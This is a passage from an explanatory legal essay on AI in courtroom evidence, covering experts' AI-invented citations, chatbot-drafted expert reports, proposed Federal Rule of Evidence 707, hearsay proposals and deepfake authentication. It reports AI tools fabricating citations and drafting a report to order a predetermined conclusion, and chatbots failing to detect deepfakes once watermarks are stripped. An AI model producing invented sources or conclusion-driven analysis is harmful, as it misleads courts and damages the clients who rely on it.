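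The judge, Susan van Keulen, struck the paragraph that relied on the citation and said the error undermined the credibility of the whole declaration. She ordered Anthropic to produce 5 million records, when it had offered 1 million and the publishers had asked for 25 million, according to *Magistrate Judge van Keulen strikes part of Anthropic's Olivia Chen's declaration* (2025), on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World.

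The more important question was whether the real article supported Chen. It recommended a relative margin of error between 10% and 50% when estimating how often something rare happens, and she had proposed 25%. Dukanovic called her figure consistent with the article. Concord Music (2025) pointed out in its reply that the article did not give that figure. The choice matters because the required sample size grows with the inverse square of the margin, so moving from 25% to 10% multiplies it by (25/10)², or 6.25. A reader could find the false title by looking it up, but would need some statistics to see why the margin mattered.

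Invented references helped to end *LeDoux v. Outliers*, in which an Army nurse claimed that contaminated supplements had made her fail a drug test. Kim (2026) describes how the defense checked her lawyer's filings against the sources and gave the judge tables of the errors. One expert report cited articles that did not exist, and another repeated the same mistakes, which suggested that the lawyer had helped write both. The lawyer eventually conceded that she had helped prepare the reports and that the citations came from two AI tools she did not know how to use.

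The judge fined her $3,000, according to Mealey's *Judge Excludes Expert After AI Errors, Grants Summary Judgment* (2026). In August 2026 the judge excluded an expert under Rule 702, found too little evidence left for a trial, and dismissed the nurse's claims for good, so no jury decided whether the supplements were contaminated. NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations* (2026) points out that this can harm a client far more than a fine on the lawyer.

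### Whose opinion is it?

An expert's report can have accurate references and still contain little of the expert's own thinking. The blog Drug & Device Law describes a 172-page report that an expert submitted in the Celsius bankruptcy in 2023. AI wrote it within 72 hours, and the expert said a person would have needed more than 1,000. He had not read the sources it cited, and the court excluded it as unreliable. The blog argues that courts should care less about false citations than about experts who repeat AI-generated opinions as their own, because courts already stop one expert from parroting another.

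The opponent first has to find out what the software did. In *Khoury v. Intermountain Health Care*, a Utah case about medical billing, nobody on the expert's own side knew that he had used ChatGPT until the opposing lawyers questioned him under oath before trial. Dyer and colleagues report that his report was full of misquotations. The case ended in September 2025, before the judge ruled on whether to exclude him.

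An expert's chatbot prompts can reveal more than the finished report. After a 2020 factory explosion in Houston killed three people, residents sued 3M, accusing it of failing to service the gas detectors properly. Koebler (2026) reported in *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault* that 3M's expert had asked ChatGPT for a report that would "show how 3M is 0% at fault for the explosion". The plaintiffs claimed that ChatGPT had produced more than 80% of the report, according to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial*. The prompt gave them strong evidence that the expert had started with his conclusion, though it does not prove that the conclusion was wrong. Opponents may not always get such records, because federal civil rules generally protect drafts of an expert's report, and a party could argue that a chatbot conversation is part of a draft.

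Judges have been more tolerant when experts formed their opinions before consulting AI. In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight* (2025), an expert on tool design finished his report and then asked ChatGPT how best to attach the head of a tool to its handle. The answer matched his opinion. Winston & Strawn's *EDNY Allows Experts Use of ChatGPT to Confirm Alternative Design* quotes the judge as seeing "little risk" that this had affected his opinion. That seems right, though the match added little support. Ranson had also used a chatbot as a check, but the Harbor Freight expert had decades of practical experience to support his opinion.

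Opponents who learn that an expert used AI have to act quickly. On September 1, 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Las Vegas refused to give the government more time to respond to an expert who had used AI to improve his grammar. Mealey's *Government Won't Get More Time To Respond To Expert Who Used AI* (2026) reports that the government had known about the AI use for more than two months.

England is moving toward routine disclosure of experts' AI use. In *Cornwall Council v M* (2026), an independent social worker had used Copilot to prepare assessments of parents and of relatives who might care for the children. The judge found that AI had influenced a significant part of the work and could not give the assessments much weight. The Civil Justice Council, an advisory body, has since recommended that experts disclose any AI that produced or informed a significant part of their reports. *UK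 judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) quotes Joanna Smith, a judge who co-chaired the council's working group, as expecting experts to explain their method but to name the tool only "exceptionally". But an opponent would need the tool's name, its version and the prompts to repeat the expert's work.

### How strictly judges screen experts

Published rulings cannot show how often judges exclude experts who use AI, because judges mostly write about experts whom an opponent has challenged, and opponents cannot challenge AI use they do not know about.

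Older research gives a rough idea of how judges treat experts in general. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, surveyed judges about their most recent civil trial with expert testimony. About a quarter of the judges surveyed in 1991, before *Daubert*, had excluded or limited some of that testimony, compared with about four in ten in 1998. These figures describe trials rather than individual experts, and they predate current AI tools by decades.

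Criminal courts have been more lenient, at least toward prosecution experts. In a 2000 review of decisions after *Daubert*, the legal scholar Michael Risinger reported that civil defendants usually won their challenges to plaintiffs' experts, while criminal defendants almost always lost their challenges to the government's experts. A 2009 National Research Council report on forensic science also found that judges rarely excluded or restricted prosecution experts. The same report found little scientific support for several forensic methods that courts routinely admitted, including bite-mark comparison, so better evidence may not fully explain the prosecutors' success.

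Money probably explains part of the difference. A company facing a large claim can hire experts to challenge the other side's experts, but many criminal defendants cannot. Appeals courts also defer to a trial judge's ruling on an expert unless it was unreasonable. Judges tend to follow earlier decisions admitting the same technique, so one weak challenge can make later ones harder.

Judges in criminal cases sometimes exclude prosecution software, as a New York judge did with Cybercheck, but in *Puloka* the judge excluded the defense's evidence. Courts will have to make many more such decisions. *AI Takes the Stand*, by the law firm Morvillo Abramowitz, describes parties offering, mostly through experts, cryptocurrency tracing, stock-trading analyses and machine-learning models that flag anomalies in billing data.

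### Experts appointed by the court

Rule 706 lets a federal judge appoint a neutral expert. The expert must share their findings with the parties, and each side can question the expert and still call its own experts. In a criminal case, public funds cover the expert's fee. In most civil cases, the parties pay it in shares that the judge sets.

A neutral expert could have helped Schopf, who wrote that he had no objective understanding of how Copilot worked. His own experiment with Copilot also carried a legal risk. An Ohio appeals court overturned another judge's ruling on Cybercheck because she had run her own Google searches. An appointed expert could run such a test openly, calculate the correct answer and let both sides question the method. For a defendant who cannot afford an expert, this might be the only independent test of the software.

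Judges seldom use their power to appoint experts. In a Federal Judicial Center study published in 1993, only about one in five federal judges had ever appointed one, and many of those had done so only once. Most saw it as a step for unusual cases and were reluctant to interfere with the parties' control of the evidence. Judges can also get general help from the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, whose new edition has a chapter on AI. *What the New Reference Manual for Scientific Evidence Teaches Us About AI* (Dellefave, 2026) highlights the manual's discussion of judges as "AI gatekeepers". A manual can suggest questions about training data or bias, but someone still has to run the program to test it.

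Court-appointed experts work best when the same question recurs in many cases. In the 1990s, a federal judge overseeing thousands of lawsuits about silicone breast implants appointed a panel of four scientists, who spent about two years reviewing whether implants caused disease. A widely used face-recognition program might justify similar effort, but a damages calculation used in only one case would not.

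Neutral experts can make the same mistakes as hired ones. The social worker in the Cornwall case was independent but still relied too heavily on Copilot. Jurors may also trust a court's expert more than a party's, which would make an undetected error more damaging. The parties would need the appointed expert's data, software version and prompts for the same reasons they need a hired expert's.

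## Proposed Rule 707 and other rules for AI output offered without an expert

Rule 702 lets a judge test the tools an expert relied on, but a party can sometimes avoid that test by having someone who merely ran the program, instead of an expert, tell the jury what it produced. A federal committee has been studying how to prevent this since 2023, but no rule was in force by December 2026.

### The gap in the current rules

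*United States v. Gafford* (2025) shows how little the proponent may have to prove. A woman whose mail was going missing put an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, in an envelope addressed to her own home and tracked it to Gafford's house. Prosecutors used her account to help convict him of delaying and embezzling mail. Gafford objected that she could not explain how an AirTag works, but a federal appeals court held that she did not have to. She had tried the device once before, by mailing it to her brother, and it had arrived.

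The court relied on Rule 901(b)(9), which lets a party authenticate the output of a process by showing that the process "produces an accurate result". This is only one way of meeting the low standard for authentication, so the judge asks whether a reasonable jury could find the result accurate, even though the wording sounds like a test of reliability. The court accepted one successful trial as enough, although a tracker that was wrong half the time would pass a single trial half the time.

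Few people would distrust an AirTag, but a court could apply the same reasoning to a much less familiar tool. Daniel Capra, a Fordham law professor who drafts rules for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules as its Reporter, told the committee in a memo (2026) that *Gafford* is exactly the kind of case that can happen when Rule 702 isn't applied to machine learning.

Under Rule 902(13), a proponent can authenticate the output of an electronic process without a witness if a qualified person certifies in writing that the process produces accurate results. The opponent can still object that the output is unreliable, but it is not obvious which rule to cite because, as Capra pointed out, no rule of evidence requires all evidence to be reliable.

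In *United States v. Gogic* (2025), a drug-trafficking case in New York, prosecutors relied on such a certificate to offer spreadsheets of intercepted messages from Sky ECC, an encrypted phone network. Three defense experts concluded in reports and letters that the spreadsheets were not the original data, that AI had probably helped to create them, and that someone had modified the files several times. The judge refused to admit the spreadsheets without better proof of accuracy. Capra thought the judge had arguably made a legal error by treating a question of reliability as one of authentication, probably because no other rule fit. A judge who applied the authentication rule in the usual way might have let the jury see the spreadsheets.

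Some lawyers doubt that the gap exists. Rule 701 already bars lay witnesses from giving opinions that require specialized knowledge, and a detective who tells the jury that two faces match because software matched them arguably gives such an opinion. But the detective can avoid giving an opinion by testifying only to what appeared on the screen, much as the woman in *Gafford* testified to where her AirTag went.

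Abolishing Rule 901(b)(9) would be one way to reduce the confusion. In October 2025, Capra warned that doing so could make it harder to authenticate simple machine output that nobody seriously disputes. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, tests that concern by examining how courts use the rule in federal opinions issued between January 2020 and April 2026 and what would change without it. Abolition alone would not protect parties opposing the evidence, because the methods in Rule 901(b) are only examples. Proponents could still rely on the general standard in Rule 901(a), which does not mention accuracy.

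### Two drafts of Rule 707

In November 2024, the committee agreed to draft AI rules, according to Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules* (2024). It published the first version of Rule 707 for comment in August 2025. According to the rule's main sentence, quoted in Zierman's *Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026), it would apply to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert, if the evidence "would be subject to Rule 702 if testified by a witness". A judge could admit such evidence only if it met Rule 702's four requirements.

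To apply the rule, a judge would ask whether a person who testified to the machine's conclusion would have to be an expert. Anyone can read an email aloud, so the rule would not cover a printed email. A person who estimated how strongly a DNA mixture pointed to a suspect would need expertise, so the rule would cover software that did the same.

After the public comments, Capra prepared several new versions. The committee preferred the one that Furman set out in his May 2026 report.

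| | August 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | "Machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert | "A product of artificial intelligence" offered without an expert |
| Reliability test | Refers the judge to Rule 702(a)–(d) | Writes the same four requirements into Rule 707 |
| Need for an expert | None in the text | The proponent must ordinarily provide one to establish admissibility |
| Other proof of reliability | Allowed in any case | Allowed "in exceptional circumstances" |
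| Notice to the opponent | None in the text | Reasonable notice, so that the opponent has a fair opportunity to respond |
| Exemption | "Simple scientific instruments" | Facts so well established that a judge can accept them without proof |
| Definition of the technology | None | Taken from a 2020 federal statute on AI |

Suppose police copy the messages on a suspected drug dealer's phone and run them through an AI program, which labels the defendant the dealer's "key contact". The officer who ran the program does not know how it picked out the defendant. Two participants in the committee's May meeting, the federal defender Nicole Owens and the Berkeley law professor Andrea Roth, gave similar examples, and both distinguished copying a phone's contents from using software to draw inferences about those contents.

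Under the 2025 text, Rule 707 would apply because the label is machine-generated and a human analyst who reached the same conclusion would probably have to qualify as an expert. Prosecutors would have to show that the program had enough data, used a reliable method and applied it properly to these messages. They could try to show this with the vendor's validation study and no expert. In November 2025, the committee tentatively added a warning to its explanatory note that proponents would find it difficult, and sometimes impossible, to do this without an expert. If the judge was satisfied anyway, the officer could read the label to the jury.

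Under the 2026 text, prosecutors would also have to notify the defense in advance, and they would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the program reliably produced the label. But the expert might never appear before the jury. Roth read "provide" to mean that the expert would not have to testify in every case, because parties already submit experts' conclusions in writing at admissibility hearings. On that reading, prosecutors could file a statement from the vendor's chief scientist, win the ruling, and have the same officer read out the same label.

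Capra had drafted a stricter version that required an expert at trial as well, so that the opponent would have someone to cross-examine. The committee preferred the more flexible version. It suggests in its draft note that judges consider warning jurors that machine output can be wrong and that they should not assume it is reliable.

### What the judge would look for

The draft note could help opponents more than the rule itself. It lists questions for judges to consider, including whether the training data represents the population involved in the case and whether anyone has validated the system under similar conditions. Judges would also ask what records the system keeps and whether anyone can reproduce the output. They would ask whether the opponent and independent evaluators have access, for example through research licenses, and whether the opponent has received enough information about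 how and why the process works.

Defendants in New Jersey and Ohio had to fight for disclosure of much of this information. Under Rule 707, a vendor's refusal to supply it could count against the party offering the evidence. That would give prosecutors a reason to choose vendors that allow testing. But these questions appear only in the note, which guides judges without binding them, so a judge could admit the output even if several answers were unfavorable.

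Under the committee's draft note, judges should usually find a system's method unproven if nobody can explain the system. A proponent could still succeed by having an expert describe how the system was trained and by showing, for example through validation studies, that it seldom makes mistakes.

Legal scholars disagree about whether testing can make up for a missing explanation. Capra's memo quotes a 2024 article by Andrew Jurs and Scott DeVito, who argue that courts should admit AI evidence only if its method is transparent. They describe a program that appeared to distinguish huskies from wolves but was detecting snow, which was common in the husky photographs. Testing the program on more photographs of the same kind would not have exposed the fault.

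Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney, whose 2025 article is also in the memo, would accept good independent testing instead. They borrow an AI textbook's example of choosing between an untested plane with a detailed explanation of why it is safe and a well-maintained plane that has completed 100 flights but comes with no explanation. They add that nobody yet appears to have run tests of generative AI that would satisfy *Daubert*.

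The committee's note mostly follows their approach, and its requirement of validation under similar conditions is a sensible response to the husky problem. A photograph of a husky on grass would have revealed the fault. But someone has to think of taking that photograph, and the vendor has little reason to.

### What counts as artificial intelligence

Most commentators thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a conservative public-interest law group, pointed out that a computer printout is literally machine-generated. The original rule applied only to output that would be expert testimony if a witness gave it, so it would not have covered most printouts, but lawyers might still have argued about whether it did.

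The narrower term could leave out software with the same problems as AI. The Alcotest breath-testing machine in New Jersey had an ordinary programming error, and much DNA software applies statistical formulas that people wrote. Jurors cannot check the output of either, but a lawyer could plausibly argue that neither is artificial intelligence. An AirTag may not be AI either, so the redraft might not change the result in *Gafford*, the case Capra used to show why a rule was needed.

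The statutory definition does not settle these questions. It covers machine-based systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" to meet objectives set by people, which could arguably include a smart thermostat. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that Roth had suggested the phrase "computer-generated conclusions", which helpfully describes why the evidence needs checking. A computer that draws conclusions from a message poses different risks from one that only stores it, whether or not either uses AI.

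### The arguments over the rule

The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed Rule 707. According to its *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*, the College argued that AI output often functions like expert testimony and that parties should not be able to use AI to bypass the safeguards for human experts. Without such a rule, a party whose expert could not explain a program might do better by dropping the expert and offering the printout. That would be hard to justify, because it would reward the party for removing the only witness who could answer questions about the program.

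Other supporters, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, told the committee that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Owens said federal defenders were seeing it too. Published opinions may understate how often this happens, because a judge who lets an officer read out a result may not write about it.

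The Justice Department preferred to have no Rule 707. Its representative on the committee, Elizabeth Shapiro, said the problem had not yet come up in court. She thought judges could already require an expert under Rule 611, which gives them control over how parties present evidence. She also warned that many common tools combine AI with other technology, so prosecutors might have to defend familiar tools repeatedly. She doubted that the exemption for well-established facts would prevent this, because judges would apply it subjectively.

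The cases in Capra's memo give the department some support. The judge in *Gogic* excluded the evidence under existing rules. In another case, *Gatlin v. Welle* (2025), a man sued over his arrest and jailing in St. Louis, which rested largely on a false face-recognition match. The rule would not have prevented that arrest, because it would apply only to evidence offered at trial. It would not have helped Craig Johnson in Maryland either, because prosecutors never showed his jury the match.

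That leaves *Gafford* as the memo's clearest example of a court admitting a machine's output with little foundation. But Rule 611 is a weak substitute for a reliability test because it lets a judge demand an expert without saying when the judge must. A defendant would therefore have trouble winning an appeal if the judge declined.

Civil litigators raised a different objection. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) supported the rule's goals but predicted that its text would encourage unreliable evidence. Lawyers who offer AI output without an expert today cannot be sure that the judge will allow it. A rule that set out how to offer such evidence might make the practice seem normal, and a busy judge might treat the rule's requirements as a checklist. The American Association for Justice's *Proposed Rule 707 Machine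 Generated Evidence* (2026) also criticized the rule. The association mainly represents plaintiffs' lawyers, who usually oppose the companies that support Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that also had doubts about the rule.

Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this". She was probably right about the law, but her answer does not settle the objection, because a permitted practice can become more common once a rule describes it. The redraft partly addresses the critics' concern by normally requiring an expert.

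Others wanted standards written for machines. In testimony for the January 15 hearing, published by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), one witness objected to making readers translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" into terms that suit algorithms. For example, "sufficient facts or data" could refer to the thousands of conversations that trained the phone program or to the messages on one phone. Capra answered that separate standards would subject the same program to different tests depending on whether an expert testified about it. The draft note's instruction that judges consider the training data partly addresses the ambiguity in "sufficient facts or data".

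### Where the proposal stands

Five witnesses spoke at the January 15 hearing, where lawyers were skeptical, according to Bloomberg Law's *Draft Courts Rule on AI-Created Evidence Draws Lawyers’ Scrutiny* (2026). A longer hearing followed on January 29, for which the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Hearing Schedule* (2026) lists Roth and speakers from the American Association for Justice and the American Civil Liberties Union.

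The committee had received 59 written comments by the February 16 deadline. Three supported the rule as written, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it.

On May 7, 2026, the committee agreed that the redraft had changed so much that it needed another round of public comment. Instead of starting one, members voted unanimously to keep discussing it in the fall with technologists and practicing lawyers. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated that any version was now more than three years from taking effect. Federal rules need approval from several judicial bodies, including the Supreme Court, and Congress then has time to block them. Furman told the committee that even a rule published in the summer of 2026 could not take effect before December 2028, so a year's delay moved the earliest date to December 2029.

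Before the fall meeting, Lawyers for Civil Justice, in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, asked the committee to consider whether it needed AI rules at all. The committee met in Boston on October 15. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, reports that the meeting opened with a panel on deepfakes, which a separate draft rule, 901(c), addresses.

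Judges as well as lawyers have objected, and the rulemaking is stuck, according to the headline of Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. The committee's parent body, which decides whether to publish drafts for comment, next meets on January 5, 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Watch-Only Meeting on Court Evidence Rules Set for May*. Until a new rule takes effect, a party challenging AI output offered without an expert has only the existing rules to rely on.

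### Treating AI statements as hearsay

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would fill the gap by changing the definition of hearsay. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reprints the abstract of Bellin's forthcoming *Harvard Law Review* article. Bellin thinks existing rules can handle AI forgeries and experts who use AI, but he is concerned about lay witnesses who repeat AI output. He writes that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator, although the officer generally could not repeat the same conclusion from a bystander.

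The difference arises because the current definition of hearsay covers only human speakers, as the Haub Advocacy Blog explains. Bellin would extend the definition to statements by artificial intelligence, so the general ban on hearsay and its exceptions would apply to them.

Suppose a store owner uploads security footage and staff photographs to a chatbot, which names one employee as the thief. The owner wants to repeat this answer at trial. Under Bellin's definition, the answer is an out-of-court statement, and the prosecution is offering it to prove that the employee is the thief, so the judge would exclude it unless an exception applied. The most likely exception is Rule 807, which admits some hearsay that has sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness, but a single chatbot answer would have few. The prosecution could instead call a face-comparison expert, whose testimony would have to satisfy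 Rule 702.

If the employee sued for wrongful dismissal, the owner could repeat the chatbot's answer to explain why he fired her, because he would not be offering it to prove that she was a thief. Hearsay law already makes this distinction for human statements.

This approach has an advantage over Rule 707 for an opponent with little money. Trial lawyers routinely object to hearsay, and they can do so without hiring an expert or finding a flaw in the program. The proponent then has to justify the evidence or do without it.

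The hearsay exceptions are less reassuring. One admits many routine business records because companies depend on keeping them accurately. Suppose a bank uses AI to flag suspicious payments and stores the results. The program could make the same mistake every day without anyone at the bank noticing. Yet if the records met the exception's basic conditions, the opponent would have to show that they were untrustworthy, which is hard for someone who cannot examine the system. Rule 707 would leave the burden of showing reliability with the party offering the output.

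Other hearsay exceptions make little sense for software. Courts admit remarks that people blurt out after a shock partly because the speaker has had no time to invent a lie, and a chatbot has no comparable state. Lawmakers would also have to distinguish AI statements from clock readings and phone logs, and much the same problem arose in drafting Rule 707.

Furman doubts that hearsay law suits a machine nobody can cross-examine. Bellin's approach partly addresses this concern, because a judge can exclude the machine's statement. But when a hearsay exception applies, the jury would hear the machine's conclusion without an expert to cross-examine, as it might under Rule 707.

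### Rules outside the federal courts

Many states model their evidence rules on the federal ones, so federal delay tends to slow state rulemaking too. Bellin reports that states have not reached a consensus. The Colorado Supreme Court (2025) put Rule 707 on its evidence committee's agenda in December 2025 and scheduled the committee's next meeting for a year later. An agenda from the Vermont Judiciary (2026) shows its committee following the federal proposal and asking members to share their experiences with AI evidence.

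Ontario, Canada, has moved toward rules for AI-generated evidence and deepfakes in civil cases. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reported that the province's Civil Rules Committee expected to have the text in November 2026.

In 2023, New York legislator Clyde Vanel proposed a bill that would instead let courts admit an AI's output only if independent evidence "substantially supported" it, according to Law360's *NY Bill Proposes New Admissibility Rules For AI Evidence* (2023). The bill covered AI that generates new information or reaches conclusions, but not AI that only makes the analysis of evidence more efficient.

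That requirement would stop a prosecutor from relying on a chatbot's answer alone, and a judge could apply it without understanding the software. But supporting evidence may not be as independent as it looks. In Johnson's case, face-recognition software led police to arrest him, and the store clerk identified him only after he was put on trial. A judge might have counted her testimony as support for the match, even though she would not have seen him in court without the match.

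## Suspected deepfakes and the proof that a recording is authentic

Rule 707 would not cover deepfakes, because the party offering one presents it as an ordinary recording. For now, judges must handle them under the authentication rules.

### How a fake gets past the judge

In *Burnley v. Valentin* (2026), a federal case in Virginia over a settlement agreement, the plaintiff offered a recording of a phone call and said the defendant was speaking on it. The defendant called it a deepfake. After a hearing, the judge accepted the recording as authentic because a person who knew the defendant's voice had identified it. In an April 2026 memo to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, Capra objected that this was too little proof, since deepfakes can fool people who know a voice well.

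The judge was applying the rule as it stands. Under Rule 901(b)(1), a witness with knowledge can authenticate an item, and a friend who recognizes a face or voice usually qualifies. But a person making a fake tries to copy the features that a friend would recognize. Sarah Barrington and colleagues (2025) found that listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real person's about 80% of the time. Those listeners were hearing strangers, so close relatives might do better.

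Some orders do not require a witness who recognizes the voice. Scott Schlegel, an appeals judge in Louisiana, told NBC News that his wife could use cheap software to fake a threatening message in his voice and take it to any courthouse. "The judge will sign that restraining order," he said. Judges often issue emergency orders before the other side can challenge the evidence.

### One video under the current rule and the draft

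The committee has drafted a new Rule 901(c) for such cases, and Furman included the latest version in his May 2026 report. Under the draft rule, the opponent would have to give a reason for suspicion, and the proponent would then have to meet a higher standard than usual.

Suppose a landlord sues a former tenant for wrecking a kitchen. He offers a phone video of the tenant smashing the cabinets with a hammer, and the tenant says it is a deepfake. Under current law, a neighbor could testify that she knows the tenant and the kitchen and recognizes both in the video. A reasonable jury could believe her, so the judge would normally admit the video, even if the judge thought it was probably fake. The tenant could then try to persuade the jury that the video is fake.

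Under the draft, the tenant would first have to present "evidence sufficient to support a finding of fabrication". An airline record placing him in another city that day would probably be enough, but saying that anyone can make a deepfake would not. He would also have to give the landlord reasonable notice before trial, unless the judge excused him.

The landlord would then have to persuade the judge that the video was more likely than not authentic. Under the committee's explanatory note, the neighbor's testimony would not usually be enough at this stage. The landlord could let an expert examine his phone, or call someone who saw the tenant swing the hammer. If the judge found the evidence evenly balanced, the jury would not see the video.

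Under the draft, the tenant would first have to meet the same low standard that the landlord has to meet today. Both can meet it, because a reasonable person could believe either of them. Current law leaves that conflict to the jury, while the draft would have the judge resolve it first.

The draft covers only fakes made with generative AI, so the tenant would need evidence of how the video was made as well as that it was false. An airline record shows only that it was false. A judge might infer that AI was used, but the landlord could argue that someone could have made the video with an ordinary video editor. Capra accepted that "generative AI" might be too narrow, but he relied on law professor Rebecca Delfino's warning that a broader term could burden parties who merely sharpen security footage with AI. The enhanced video in *Puloka* shows that sharpening can also add detail the camera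 never recorded. The committee is still considering whether the draft should cover all AI.

### If nobody can detect the fake

The first step may require evidence that the opponent cannot provide. A perfect fake contains no flaw to point out, and a tenant who spent the evening at home alone has no airline record to contradict the recording. The better the fake, the less likely the tenant is to reach the stage where the landlord must prove the recording is authentic.

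Capra's memo gives only a partial answer. He argues that existing law is worse because it leaves almost every question of authenticity to the jury when deepfakes are "so easy to make and undetectable". That is a good reason for the higher standard in the second step, but it does not help an opponent who cannot satisfy the first.

Judges may be willing to accept evidence from outside the recording. In a January 2026 Federal Judicial Center survey, 679 federal judges who had never faced a deepfake challenge described what they would require before looking into one. About 42% wanted some minimal evidence, such as an affidavit, and another 35% wanted only an argument that gave a reason for suspicion. Only 3% wanted an expert. Some judges mentioned facts such as that the person in the video had never been to the place shown.

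The draft does not settle whether a sworn denial alone would count. If it would, the tenant could meet the first step by swearing that he never touched the cabinets. But almost anyone can swear to a denial, so the step would screen out few false claims.

Better access to the original would help more. Lars Daniel, a digital forensics examiner whose *Forbes* article Capra reprints, thinks examining the source device is the only consistently reliable way to authenticate evidence. A phone keeps records of when each file appeared and which program created it. If a threatening message appears in a screenshot but not in the phone's message database, it is probably fake. Examining the device can still fail, because someone can use the phone to photograph an AI-generated image on a monitor.

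But the proponent usually has the device. In a civil case, the tenant could ask to inspect it during discovery. A criminal defendant has fewer options. In *United States v. Martinez* (2026), a defendant in California claimed that wiretap recordings were fabricated and asked to inspect the recording equipment. The judge refused, reasoning that the government could authenticate the recordings and that the defendant could argue his point to the jury. Capra criticized the ruling for letting an unsupported claim reach the jury. Under the draft, the same refusal could leave a defendant unable to support a true claim.

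### How well people and software spot fakes

The best-known deepfake that an American court has caught was crude. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (2025), a California housing dispute, the plaintiffs submitted a video of a supposed witness. According to NBC News, Judge Victoria Kolakowski sensed that something was wrong. The witness spoke in a monotone, and her mouth did not match her words. Kolakowski could compare the video with a genuine one of the same person. Metadata in one of the plaintiffs' files also listed an iPhone 6, although their account required features found only on an iPhone 15 or later.

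Kolakowski penalized the plaintiffs by dismissing their case. She remained suspicious of their other exhibits but wrote that the court lacked "the time, funding, or technical expertise" to test them. Capra called the video "one of the worst deepfakes ever", so its detection is weak evidence of how a court would handle a good one.

Alexander Diel and colleagues (2024) combined the results of experiments from 56 papers and found that people correctly identified material as fake or genuine about 56% of the time, which was not reliably better than guessing. Participants in such experiments know that some items are fake. Jurors might be less suspicious, although they would also hear other evidence about where a recording came from.

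General chatbots are no substitute for an expert. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, tested three of them on 20 videos made with OpenAI's Sora. After NewsGuard removed the visible watermarks with a free tool, Grok failed to identify the videos as AI-generated 95% of the time, ChatGPT 92.5% and Gemini 78%. With the watermarks in place, Gemini identified every video, while ChatGPT failed 7.5% of the time and Grok 30%. The chatbots relied mostly on the watermarks, which a person trying to deceive a court would remove.

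Specialized detectors do better in laboratories than on material from the internet. Nuria Chandra and colleagues (2025) tested open-source detectors on fakes that had circulated in 2024, and their scores on a standard measure of performance on video were about half those in older tests. Daniel cites a report by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, which concluded that no method was reliable on its own across different kinds of content and attack.

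A detector's score can also mislead a court that takes it at face value. Suppose a program catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of genuine videos. If 20 of every 1,000 videos are fake, it will flag 18 fakes and 98 genuine videos, so only about 16% of the flagged videos will be fake. If half the videos are fake, 90% of the flagged videos will be. A party using the result to challenge a video therefore needs other reasons to suspect it, and an expert who can say how the program performs on compressed phone footage.

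Cameras could attach a cryptographic record to an image when they capture it, showing which device took it and any later edits. Several large camera makers have joined efforts to do this, but most photographs offered in court today carry no such record.

### False claims that genuine recordings are fake

The same difficulty helps people who want to discredit real evidence. As the public learns about deepfakes, a person caught on camera can more plausibly say that the recording is fake, an advantage that the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named the "liar's dividend."

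In *State v. Amyda* (2026), a man on trial in Iowa for sexual abuse said that a video of the act might be a deepfake. He had no evidence for this, and an appeals court upheld the decision to admit the video. But the court treated the possibility of a deepfake as a question of how much weight to give the video, and the defendant had been able to argue his theory to the jury.

Rejecting a claim that a recording was altered can take a lot of work. In *DeMissie v. Ford* (2026), a man who had sued over a fight with casino guards in Las Vegas said that someone had inserted speech into the footage. He pointed to a 2.44-second jolt in the picture. The casino's side submitted a forensic analyst's report, and the police submitted a sworn statement about their cameras. The judge also watched the footage and found no sign of alteration.

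New York's highest court went much further to guard against fakes in *Matter of M.S.* (2026), a family case about videos that appeared to show an adult having sex with a child. The court held, by four votes to three, that nobody had properly authenticated the videos. A person who had held them had technical skills. The majority gave no weight to furniture in the videos matching the real room, because it reasoned that most deepfakes alter genuine images of real places.

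That reasoning is sound up to a point, since a forger who has been in a room can easily reproduce its appearance. But the dissenting judges pointed out that nobody had produced evidence of a forgery. Judge Madeline Singas feared that parties would now need an expert whenever an opponent "cries 'deepfake'", and she cited draft Rule 901(c) as a better approach. Under the draft, a custodian's technical skill would probably not have been enough to start an inquiry. If the videos were genuine, the ruling kept out direct evidence of child abuse.

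The draft rule deals mainly with challenges to particular recordings. For broader attacks on all video, its note relies on powers that judges already have. Rule 403 lets them exclude evidence that would mostly confuse or prejudice the jury. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld a decision to exclude a demonstration of how easily someone could fake a text message. The demonstration had no connection to the messages in the case. Judges can also stop lawyers from claiming that a recording is fake when they have no evidence for it.

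Canadian judges have received similar advice. Mach (2026), in *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*, reported that the council had updated its guidance to cover deepfakes. Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, explains that the guidance tells judges not to accept a deepfake claim merely because the technology exists, but also not to dismiss it without consideration. It cites *R. v. Medow*, a 2025 Ontario case in which the judge accepted that deepfakes were improving but rejected unsupported claims about police body-camera footage.

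### What federal judges have encountered

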